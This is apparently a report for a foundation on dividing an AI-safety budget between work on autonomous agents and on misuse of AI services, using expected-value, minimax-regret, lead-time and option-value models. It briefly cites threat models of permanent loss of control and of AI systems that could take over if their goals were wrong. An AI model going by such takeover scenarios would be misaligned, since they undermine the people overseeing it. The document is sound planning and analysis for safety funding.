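The surveys suggest that most businesses were still far from meeting the delegation test in 2026, though large companies were moving towards it. Agents could be dangerous before they are widely adopted, because the companies that develop AI can use their most capable agents internally before customers have them. A survey of retailers would not show this. Early adopters may also lack good controls. In Deloitte's survey of 3,235 leaders, only about a fifth of organisations had established ways of governing autonomous agents, although nearly three quarters planned to deploy them within two years.

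Counting the firms that use agents can also hide where most of the agents are. Suppose that 95 firms run ten agents each and five firms run 2,000 each. A survey would report that 5 percent of firms use agents heavily, but those firms would run 91 percent of the agents. If each agent were equally likely to cause an accident, about 91 percent of accidents would, on average, happen at those five firms. A foundation could then do more good by helping them supervise their agents than by writing guidance for the other 95.

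Most of the organisations that publish these figures also have something to sell. Deloitte found that 74 percent of leaders expect at least moderate use of agents within two years. It uses this finding to argue for a "more autonomous operating model", on a page that advertises its consulting services. It also predicts that the market for agents will be worth $35 billion by the end of the decade, or as much as $45 billion if companies coordinate their agents well. Commercial interests could bias adoption figures up or down, because a consultant can win clients by reporting that their rivals are ahead or that hardly anyone is ready.

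Plans deserve more scepticism when they are harder to carry out. American firms predicted their use of AI accurately, perhaps because starting to use a chatbot takes little effort. McKinsey's respondents expected more than twice as many workforce reductions as occurred. Forecasts that agents will soon run whole processes with little supervision are closer to the workforce predictions, because companies would have to reorganise.

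The foundation could fill the largest gap in this evidence by using its own survey to ask organisations how many agents they run, which actions those agents take without approval, and how long the work could continue if someone switched them off.

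## How should a budget be split, and which mistake costs more?

Surveys and forecasts can help the foundation estimate how likely agents are to take over most AI work, but the foundation also has to judge how much good its money would do in either case. The invented example of 100 units shows how the two judgements combine.

The foundation splits a budget of 100 units, spending a on agent work, such as research on overseeing long unsupervised jobs, and s on services work, such as preventing misuse. If agents arrive, the agent work is worth 2√a and the services work is worth nothing. If services last, the services work is worth √s and the agent work is worth nothing. The square roots represent diminishing returns. The foundation funds the best proposals first, so four times the money does only twice as much good. The factor of 2 assumes that a given sum does twice as much good on agents in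 an agentic world as on services in a services world. The example also assumes that the foundation commits all its money now, although it may be worth keeping some back until it knows more.

### The best split for a given probability

If agents arrive with probability p, the expected value of a split is:

V = p × 2√a + (1 − p) × √s

At the best split, the foundation gains nothing by moving a little money from one side to the other. One more unit of agent work adds about p/√a to the expected value, and one more unit of services work adds about (1 − p)/(2√s). Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

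a/s = (2p/(1 − p))²

If p is 0.4, the expression in brackets is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Its square is 16/9, so the foundation should spend 64 units on agents and 36 on services.

| Probability of agents | Agent work | Services work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 33⅓% | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 64 | 36 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 90 | 10 |

The best split changes quickly with the probability, but small mistakes in the split lose little expected value. At 50 percent, the best split has an expected value of 11.2, compared with 11.0 for the 64/36 split. Staff who can't decide between 40 and 50 percent therefore have little to gain from settling the question. Putting everything into services would be a serious mistake, with an expected value of only 5.

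Without diminishing returns, the foundation should not hedge at all. Suppose the two kinds of work were worth 2a and s, so that each unit spent on agents always added 2p and each unit spent on services always added 1 − p. The foundation should then put all 100 units into agents if p is above 1/3 and all 100 into services if p is below 1/3. The hedge in the table therefore comes from diminishing returns and not from caution, since a foundation that maximises expected value will choose the option with the best average outcome, however risky it is. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate about whether donors should spread their gifts, Scott makes the same distinction, calling caution "disaster aversion" and diminishing returns "low-hanging fruit".

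Returns diminish with the whole field's spending, so the foundation has to count other funders' money. Suppose others have already spent 150 units on agents and 50 on services. With the foundation's 100, the field has 300 units, and at p = 0.4 it should spend 192 of them on agents. The foundation should therefore give 42 units to agents and 58 to services. If others had spent 5,000 on each side, the foundation should give all 100 to agents, because its budget would be too small to change the returns much. Tomasik (2016) similarly advises donors to spread money across small, new charities but not across large ones that can absorb far more. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* warns that many donors may choose the same favourite at once and together run into diminishing returns.

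Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to safety work diminish. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* treats logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, as a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects. With logarithmic returns, the formula has no square, and at p = 0.6 the foundation should split its money 75/25 rather than 90/10. If returns diminish more slowly than a square root, the split becomes more extreme, for example 99/1 with a^¾ and s^¾.

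Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found a similar sensitivity in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In one version, the best fixed rule expanded safety research by cutting capability research from 50 to 41 percent of computing power. When Gan replaced the square root in the value of customer services with a ¾ power, the best rule left capability research unchanged and took all the extra computing power for safety from customers.

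The same method can include robust work. If r units of it are worth √r in either world, then at p = 0.4 the foundation should spend 50 units on robust work, 32 on agents and 18 on services. The ratio of agent work to services work does not change.

### What if the world is mixed?

Many companies may settle on systems like ExxonMobil's data-repair tool, which plans its own steps but waits for a person to approve the important ones. Suppose that in such a mixed world each kind of work keeps half its value, so that a split is worth √a + ½√s. The formula still holds if the foundation replaces p with:

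P(agents) + ½P(mixed)

For example, if the chances are 20 percent for agents, 40 percent for a mixed world and 40 percent for services, the foundation should use 0.4 and split its money 64/36. It does not need a separate programme for the mixed world, because the other two programmes cover it.

That conclusion fails if the mixture needs work of its own, such as a study of how carefully people review forty repair jobs a day. Suppose m units of this work are worth √m in a mixed world and nothing elsewhere. With the same probabilities, the foundation should spend about 14 units on it, 55 on agents and 31 on services. Multiplying the value of each kind of work by the chance that it is needed gives 0.8 for agents, 0.6 for services and 0.4 for the mixture, and the budget is split in proportion to the squares of these numbers.

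### Minimising the worst regret

The foundation's board may be unable to agree on a probability. It could then choose the split that limits how badly it can go wrong. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved in the world that arrived. If agents arrive, the best choice would have been to spend everything on agents, for a value of 20. If services last, it would have been to spend everything on services, for a value of 10. The regrets are therefore:

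If agents arrive: 20 − 2√a

If services last: 10 − √s

Moving money towards agents lowers the regret if agents arrive and raises it if services last, so the larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal. This happens when 64% of the budget goes to agents and 36% to services, where the regret is 20 − 16 = 4 if agents arrive and 10 − 6 = 4 if services last. The regret could reach 5.9 with an even split and 20 with everything put into services.

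Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces it to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and reports that Britain's National Grid uses it to help decide which improvements to the electricity network to start each year. Public bodies like the rule partly because they can follow a clear procedure without defending a probability.

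People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. A maximin planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that is a 20/80 split, worth 8.9 in either world. But if an agentic world would be terrible whatever the foundation did, a maximin planner would spend everything on agents, even if the money hardly helped. Minimising regret avoids this mistake by counting only the losses that a different split could have prevented.

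Minimising regret leads to hedging even without diminishing returns. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments, know that exactly one works and have no time to find out which. If they give everyone the same treatment, everyone may die, but if they give each treatment to half the population, half will survive. Manski thinks either policy is defensible.

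If the foundation's work were worth 2a and s, the same caution would lead it to split its money about 67/33, whereas maximising expected value would put everything on one side. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) found that when the best policy is unclear, minimax regret always leads to a mix of an old policy and a new one, unless fixed costs are large or there are moral objections to mixing. Fixed costs could matter to the foundation, because a very small grant may not keep a research group going.

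The 64/36 split also has the highest expected value at p = 0.4. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value, because the best achievable result in each world does not depend on the foundation's choice. The 64/36 split has a regret of 4 in both worlds, so its expected regret is 4 at any probability. No other split does better at p = 0.4, but some split does at every other probability. For example, the 80/20 split has an expected regret of 3.8 at p = 0.5. Not knowing which world will arrive therefore loses the foundation the most expected value at p = 0.4. More generally, Anderson and Zachary cite a proof that, under certain conditions on the options and the regrets, the minimax choice always maximises expected value for some set of probabilities.

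If a board's members already think the chance is around 40 percent, the match gives them two reasons to choose 64/36. The matching probability comes entirely from the assumed values of the work, so the match is not evidence that the chance is 40 percent. If the factor were 1 instead of 2, the minimax split would be 50/50 and the matching probability would be 50 percent. A foundation that has good evidence for 70 percent but chooses 64/36 gives up about 9 percent of the expected value it could have had.

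### Objections to minimising regret

Savage lost confidence in this kind of rule. In his 1971 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day. He preferred decisions based on personal probabilities.

One well-known objection to minimising the worst regret is that an option the planner rejects can change the planner's choice. Suppose a partner offers to add 156 units if the foundation puts its whole budget into services. The total of 256 units would be worth 16 if services last, but accepting would leave a regret of 20 if agents arrive, so the foundation refuses. The offer still raises the best achievable result in a services world from 10 to 16, which increases the regret of every other split in that world. The worst regret is now smallest at 36/64, where it is 8 in either world, so the foundation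 reverses its original 64/36 split because of an offer it refused. If it maximised expected value at p = 0.4, it would also refuse the offer, which has an expected value of 9.6 compared with 10 for the 64/36 split, but it would keep that split.

The statistician Herman Chernoff called this objection "very serious" in 1954. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) replies that the rule never requires a planner to choose an option that another option beats in every possible world. He thinks planners should ask whether the rule's dependence on rejected options reduces welfare. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that nobody can judge a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context.

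These replies show that using the rule need not be irrational, but the rule can still be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable fake option can make a planner switch to any existing option that is best in at least one scenario. A partner who wanted more services work could make the foundation an offer it was sure to refuse, in order to shift its choice towards that work. The foundation could protect itself by settling its list of options before it hears from interested parties. It could also compare each result with the median option instead of the best one, a method Anderson and Zachary find harder to manipulate.

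Another objection is that the rule doesn't use probabilities. Suppose someone on the board suggests a scenario in which agents arrive and agent work is worth 4√a. Adding it to the list moves the minimax split from 64/36 to 76/24, even if its chance is one in a million. Adding the mixed world changes nothing, because the 64/36 split is already nearly the best one in that world. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has only one quantity to choose, as the foundation does here, at most two scenarios determine the answer. They warn that a planner may just be replacing arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of scenarios.

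The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign even vague probabilities. If he is right, the foundation always has some information that a strict minimax rule would not use.

A planner can meet much of this objection by using a range of probabilities, which Manski also describes. For each split, the foundation would find the highest expected regret at any probability in the range, then choose the split for which that figure is lowest. If the board agrees only that the chance of agents is between 30 and 60 percent, the answer is still 64/36. If better evidence narrows the range to between 50 and 70 percent, the answer becomes 80/20, the best split for a probability of 50 percent, the bottom of the range. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a version that gives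 some probabilities more weight than others. A range suits the foundation better than a single figure or none, because its board members can probably agree on rough limits even if they disagree about the exact number.

A low regret can also be falsely reassuring. Gan used minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research was true. In the ten where safety research does not also make AI more capable, the chosen rule left the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable rule. But if the danger continues after AI development is complete, the same rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The regret is small only because the alternatives are about as bad. (Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.)

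### Which mistake costs more?

In the example, the loss is 20 if everything is spent on services and agents arrive, and 10 if everything is spent on agents and services last. The first loss is twice the second only because the example assumes a factor of 2, so the disagreement is about whether that factor should be higher or lower.

The best reason for a high factor is that people might permanently lose control of AI systems. Gan treats this as a state nobody can leave. If the foundation spends too little on preventing misuse, people will suffer harm that the foundation cannot undo, but it can correct its next budget. Correcting the budget may achieve nothing after a permanent loss of control.

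However, the factor depends on how much good the work does as well as how bad the danger is. If losing control were 100 times as bad as the harms in a services world, but each unit of research reduced its probability by only a fiftieth as much as it reduced the probability of those harms, the factor would be 2. Nobody has good estimates of either number. Services can also cause permanent harm, for example by helping a small group take and keep power.

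Spending too much on agents also does harm, most certainly by neglecting present misuse. Criminals can already use AI services, and they will continue to do so in the years before agents become dominant, if agents ever do. The example treats services work as worthless if agents arrive, which understates its value. If services work keeps half its value in an agentic world, the best split at p = 0.4 moves from 64/36 to 50/50.

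False alarms can also do damage. If safety groups repeatedly warn that dangerous agents are about to arrive and they don't, officials may pay less attention to later warnings, including warnings about services. Suppose this damage equals ½√a in a services world. At p = 0.4, and with services work again worth nothing if agents arrive, the best split becomes 41/59. The size of the damage is invented. Most of the damage would come from public campaigns rather than technical research, so the foundation could avoid much of it by funding research on agents without announcing dates for their arrival.

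Safety research on agents may also bring them to market sooner, because agents that are easier to supervise could be easier to sell. This worry applies much less to research on detecting deception than to research on helping agents finish long jobs. AI companies already have good commercial reasons to pay for reliability, so the foundation's own effect on the market may be small.

Gan's results suggest that it is worth finding out which safety projects also advance AI's capabilities. In the main case, the worst regret was 5.9 percentage points, and it came from research with this effect. Knowing about the effect in advance would have reduced the worst regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it at all. Knowing about the effect helps because, in Gan's model, safety research that speeds up development costs customers less, so a well-informed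 regulator would choose more of it. A foundation worried about hastening the arrival of agents might reasonably choose less.

The table shows how the best split depends on the factor, including the reversed case, where the work is worth √a and 2√s. Each split lists agent work first.

| Probability of agents | Agent work worth twice as much | Equal worth | Services work worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
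| 40% | 64/36 | 31/69 | 10/90 |
| 50% | 80/20 | 50/50 | 20/80 |
| 60% | 90/10 | 69/31 | 36/64 |
| Minimax regret | 64/36 | 50/50 | 36/64 |

Reversing the factor at a probability of 50 percent moves 60 units from agents to services. Lowering the probability from 60 to 40 percent with the original factor moves only 26. The board might therefore learn more by discussing what its grants could achieve than by refining its forecast.

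A factor above 1 is plausible for work aimed directly at preventing a permanent loss of control, but the case for it is weak for agent work in general. If the board can't settle the factor, an even split is fairly safe. Across the table's nine combinations of probability and factor, its expected value is at most 11 percent below the best available. The 80/20 split falls 29 percent short in its worst case, where the chance of agents is 40 percent and services work is worth twice as much. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* similarly finds that when all investment options are highly and equally uncertain, dividing the money evenly comes close to maximising the worst expected result.

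## How early must safety work start?

The foundation's 100 units will protect few people if the work finishes too late, however well the foundation splits them. The lead time of a piece of safety work is the time from deciding to fund or begin it to having a result that someone can use. If the foundation wants a method for supervising agents that work alone for a week, it must first choose a team. The team may need to recruit and train people, and then has to find a promising approach and make it work. AI companies then have to adopt the method, and lawmakers may take years more to require it.

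### How long each stage takes

Getting a grant can take months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened its Alignment Project to applications on 30 July 2025. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September for first applications and aimed for decisions by 19 November. Ministers announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, almost seven months after the launch. (The winners may have heard earlier.)

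Private funders can be quicker. In one call for proposals, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, aimed to respond within six to eight weeks. But it is short of people to assess grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, a member of its staff estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually be delayed by another year. The post is a job advertisement, and one commenter objected that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions within a month or two. The author replied that finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet takes far more time than answering applications.

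Training researchers takes longer. MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, opened applications for its winter 2027 session on 18 August 2026. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the 12 weeks of research end on 10 April, nearly eight months later. Some fellows then continue for another six or 12 months, which brings the total to about 14 or 20 months.

The extra time seems to matter. In MATS's review of a four-month extension it ran in 2024, almost all participants felt that the original ten weeks had only been enough to build momentum and had left them far from publishable results. By the end of the extension or soon after, about three quarters had published something, in some cases a blog post or code. In a survey about five months after the programme, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, but only 18 people responded. For harder problems, such as overseeing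 systems whose work is too advanced for people to review, MATS now offers residencies of up to two years.

The field as a whole grows slowly compared with AI's abilities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and that its technical part grows by 21 percent a year. At that rate, the technical part doubles in about three years and eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they double 11 times in that period. The 21 percent figure is probably too low, because the analysis counts each organisation's present staff from the day it was founded, which inflates the early numbers. But even at 40 percent a year, the field would take about two years to double.

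A technique can take years to get from a paper into products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on the method in June 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022, about four and a half years later. The technique made the models more useful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt it. Developers might take longer to adopt a method that only makes agents safer.

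Lawmaking is even slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties take effect in stages after that. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Researchers who wanted to influence those rules needed results by then, well before any company had to comply.

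These stages overlap, and some projects can skip the first ones. An experienced, funded team might produce a useful test within a few months, while a plan that starts with training students and ends with a law could take most of a decade.

### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether people should work on distant dangers now or later. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong one, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

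Three other kinds of work are worth more when done early. The first is course setting, because a field wastes more effort the longer it heads in the wrong direction. The second is self-improvement, such as training, because skills learned sooner are useful for longer. The third is growth. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it collapse.

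Ord also gives a reason to begin some specific research early, which he calls serial depth. No matter how many builders work on a skyscraper, they cannot start the tenth floor until they have finished the ninth. Similarly, if a method for supervising agents depends on discoveries that must be made in sequence, doubling the number of researchers in the final year will not make up for a late start. Ord was less certain about this than about the rest of his argument because he did not know how many years such a sequence would take.

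This suggests the foundation should pay early for training and for tests that many teams can use, and wait to fund research on faults that appear only once companies use a particular kind of agent. But when Ord was writing, surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040, which left decades for growth to compound. A field that grows by 21 percent a year is almost seven times as large after ten years, but only 46 percent larger after two. If the shift is two years away, the foundation should fund specific research now.

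Ord still defends slow projects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps roughly 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. By transformative AI, he means systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong and that double the pace of scientific progress. The shift to agents could come much sooner. The invented forecasts used earlier put the chance of a shift within five years at 67 or 85 percent, so a five-year project to prepare for it would be on time in only 33 or 15 percent of cases.

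### Should early arrival get extra weight?

Only people working now can prepare for an early shift, while a late one leaves time for others to prepare. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this difference to argue that safety researchers might be neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon (within 20 years) rather than later (in the 50 years after that).

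He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. His first model compares a unit of work aimed at early AI with one aimed at later AI:

Early value / later value = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

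Here p is the probability of each case, and n is how relevant today's work would be in it. Subscript 1 stands for early AI and 2 for later AI. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, early AI was much less likely, but work aimed at it was about 3.3 times as valuable, mainly because much less work would be done in time.

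The second model assumes that today's work attracts more work in future, so that a 1 percent increase in the total lasts. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The later problem had received about three times as much work, which favours work on early AI. But early AI was only 0.22 times as likely, so work on it comes out 0.66 times (0.22 × 3) as valuable, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

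The estimates varied too much to settle the question. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates of each ratio gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. But the argument does not depend on the exact figures. Suppose agents have a 20 percent chance of taking over in two years, after 500 researcher-years of work on supervising them, and an 80 percent chance of doing so in ten years, after 5,000. One more researcher-year is worth 0.2/500 in the early case and 0.8/5,000 in the late one, so work for the early case is worth 2.5 times as much. (These numbers are illustrative.)

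Funders may already have corrected for this. In 2026 Ord thought governments and universities were still doing too little to prepare for early AI, but that AI safety professionals might be doing too little to prepare for later AI. He expressed a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin and recommended a balanced portfolio there.

### How fast should a funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much a funder should spend each year if it controls all the money for AI safety. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers. Spending more in one year brings diminishing returns, and unspent money grows by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, while research loses about 3 percent of its value a year. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximizes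 the chance that AGI turns out well, which follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence build up.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending 3 percent or less of their capital a year, should spend at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35 percent. The best rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard the safety problem is.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
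|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% a year | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | About 5% |

They also tested a "fire alarm", a clear warning six months or a year before AGI arrives, after which the funder can spend some of its remaining money quickly. In the model, the warning made it better to spend more beforehand, though one might expect a funder who will get such a warning to save more for it.

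The figures are rough. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". The starting capital also relied on an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole effective altruism community, a movement that funds much AI safety work. More than half of this was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it mostly ignores safety research by people the funder doesn't pay. Still, the case for spending faster when AGI is near does not depend on any one of these numbers. If the foundation took the 2030 row literally, it would spend 25 to 35 of its 100 units a year.

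### Working back from a danger level

For a particular project, the foundation can work backwards from the point at which it will need the results. Suppose a measure such as the time horizon doubles every D months and agents become dangerous when it reaches some level. A project with a lead time of L months must start L months before that point. The measure doubles L/D times during the project, so it must start at or below the following level:

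Trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

Suppose the danger level is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the lead time is 24 months. With a doubling time of four months, six doublings occur during the project, so the trigger is 167/64, or about 2.6 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | 34 minutes |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.6 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 15.5 hours |

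A foundation that waited for agents to handle week-long tasks would be far too late in all three cases. On METR's tests, the length of tasks that the leading models could complete passed 2.6 hours between February and August 2025. It had passed 15.5 hours by March 2026, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 more doublings. The models would get there in spring 2027 if the length doubles every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. A two-year project that starts at the end of 2026 would finish after both dates.

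These dates depend on an invented danger level. If the true level were ten times as high, the dates would be 3.3 doublings later, which is about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. The time horizon is also a weak guide to what agents can do in medicine or law. Even for the tasks OpenAI's researchers give to agents, the rough estimate made earlier was only three hours in October, which is just past the trigger for a four-month doubling time but well short of the trigger for a seven-month one. Agents also have to be in use before they can do much damage, and companies may not delegate month-long tasks as soon as agents can do them.

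Safety work is still useful after the trigger has passed. A supervision method that arrives a year late can still protect everyone who uses agents from then on. But the foundation now has a reason to prefer projects with short lead times. For instance, it could pay an experienced team to adapt a method that already works for short tasks before it pays to train a new team.

### Can AI shorten the lead time?

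METR's study of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up AI development, but a safety team may gain less from the same tools. Much of the help is with work that is easy to check, such as monitoring training runs. Designing new tests of AI is safety research, and METR found no use for the tests that models produced.

AI therefore probably shortens the stage of getting results more than the stage of finding a direction. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord distinguished step-by-step improvement, which current models may manage, from rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. AI could help a great deal if supervising agents mostly requires steady improvement of existing methods, but more experiments may not produce a new idea if one is needed.

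The other stages depend mainly on people. An AI model can summarise a grant application, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the applicant with the money. MATS doesn't let applicants use language models to write their applications unless a form or test specifically allows it. Companies must fit a new method into their products, and parliaments have to debate and vote. The table shows a hypothetical 24-month project in which AI doubles the speed of getting results.

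| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grant decision | 4 | 4 |
| Recruiting and training | 6 | 6 |
| Finding a direction | 3 | 3 |
| Getting results | 6 | 3 |
| Adoption by one company | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |

The same help could make AI itself improve faster. If it cuts the doubling time from four months to three, the 21-month project spans seven doublings, and its trigger falls from 2.6 hours to 1.3. The foundation would then have to start at an earlier stage of AI's development, even though the project is shorter. If AI could produce the results instantly, the lead time would be 18 months, and the trigger would only return to 2.6 hours.

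Cook and Corlouer left this interaction out of their model and expected it to make little difference. That expectation looks less safe now that AI is speeding up AI research. Ord's argument for waiting also gets stronger for some experiments, because a task that takes a team six months today may take an agent a week in 2028. But the agent will be of little use without both people who can tell whether its results are right and a company that has agreed to try them. The foundation can start arranging both now and postpone the experiments that AI is likely to make much faster.

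## What is it worth to keep safety investments flexible?

If the foundation postpones some of its experiments, it can choose their topics later, when it may know whether agents are taking over most AI work. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Economists first worked out how to measure it for decisions about wild land and factories.

### Choices that nobody can undo

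Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop wild land, given that nobody can restore it afterwards. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. A landowner doesn't know whether her land will be more valuable wild or developed, but she will find out before the second period. If she develops it now, she finds out too late. If she leaves it wild, she can still choose either use. Her option value is:

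Option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

W and D are the later benefits of wild and developed land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The formula gives how much more she can expect if she chooses after finding out than if she chooses beforehand. The result is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. It also doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs 400 and will make one item a year forever. The item sells for 100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 25 percent, a firm that builds now can expect to earn 500, for a profit of 100. If it waits a year, it builds only if the price rises, for a profit of 350. Half of 350, discounted by a year, is 140. The firm should therefore wait,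 even though building now is profitable on average. (The numbers are invented.)

Fisher argues that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more carefully. Arrow and Fisher's option value measures the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting. For the factory, learning is worth 60 and a year's delay costs 20, so the net value of waiting is 40. The foundation also needs to know the net value of waiting.

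According to the OECD, the decision rule changes in this way only when there is uncertainty, something irreversible and a chance to learn more. Spending, like environmental damage, can be irreversible. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, a standard example of equipment with only one use. A team that has spent five years learning to detect deception in AI agents is similarly specialized, although its members can retrain.

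The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to investment, but the foundation can divide its money, and its returns diminish. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, so the foundation should do its own calculation.

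Waiting can also remove options for the foundation, although it doesn't for the landowner. If agents arrive while the foundation waits, it will be too late to do the research that should have come first. Option value can therefore favour an early start. A small team working on agents now keeps open the option of a large programme later, because that programme will need experienced people to lead it.

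### How much is better information worth?

With a 40 percent chance of agents, the foundation can do no better now than the 64/36 split, which has an expected value of 10. If it could learn the truth before spending anything, it would put everything into the right kind of work. That would be worth 20 if agents arrive and 10 if services last:

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

Learning the truth is therefore worth 4. If waiting destroys a share d of the value, the foundation should wait only if 14 × (1 − d) is more than 10, so d must be less than about 29 percent. If the work loses 15 percent of its value each year, the foundation could justify waiting about two years for a definite answer.

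Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose the foundation can wait for a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever world is coming. The signal will point to agents with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. The probability that it points to agents and is right is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the signal points to agents, their chance therefore rises from 40 percent to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73 percent.

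The signal will point to services with a probability of 0.56, and the chance of agents then falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 14 percent. For any probability p, the best split has an expected value of:

V = 10 × √((2p)² + (1 − p)²)

This gives 14.80 after a signal for agents, with a split of 97/3, and 9.04 after a signal for services, with a split of 10/90. The average is 0.44 × 14.80 + 0.56 × 9.04, or about 11.6. Waiting is now worthwhile only if it loses less than about 14 percent of the value. If waiting loses 15 percent a year, the foundation could wait about 11 months.

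| How often the signal is right | Expected value after waiting | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 0% |
| 60% | 10.2 | 2% |
| 70% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 80% | 11.6 | 14% |
| 90% | 12.7 | 21% |
| 100% | 14.0 | 29% |

A weak signal is worth very little because it hardly changes the split. Learning is also worth less to a foundation that is already fairly sure which future is coming. If the foundation put the chance of agents at 90 percent, even a perfect signal would justify losing only about 5 percent of the value.

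### Committing in stages

The foundation can also commit its money gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's model, each sector chooses between an old technology and the new one. If the disaster happens, some sectors that adopted the new technology can't switch back.

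A sector should switch once the yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of the disaster that year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the damage. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that there won't be one, so more sectors should switch.

In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, after 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

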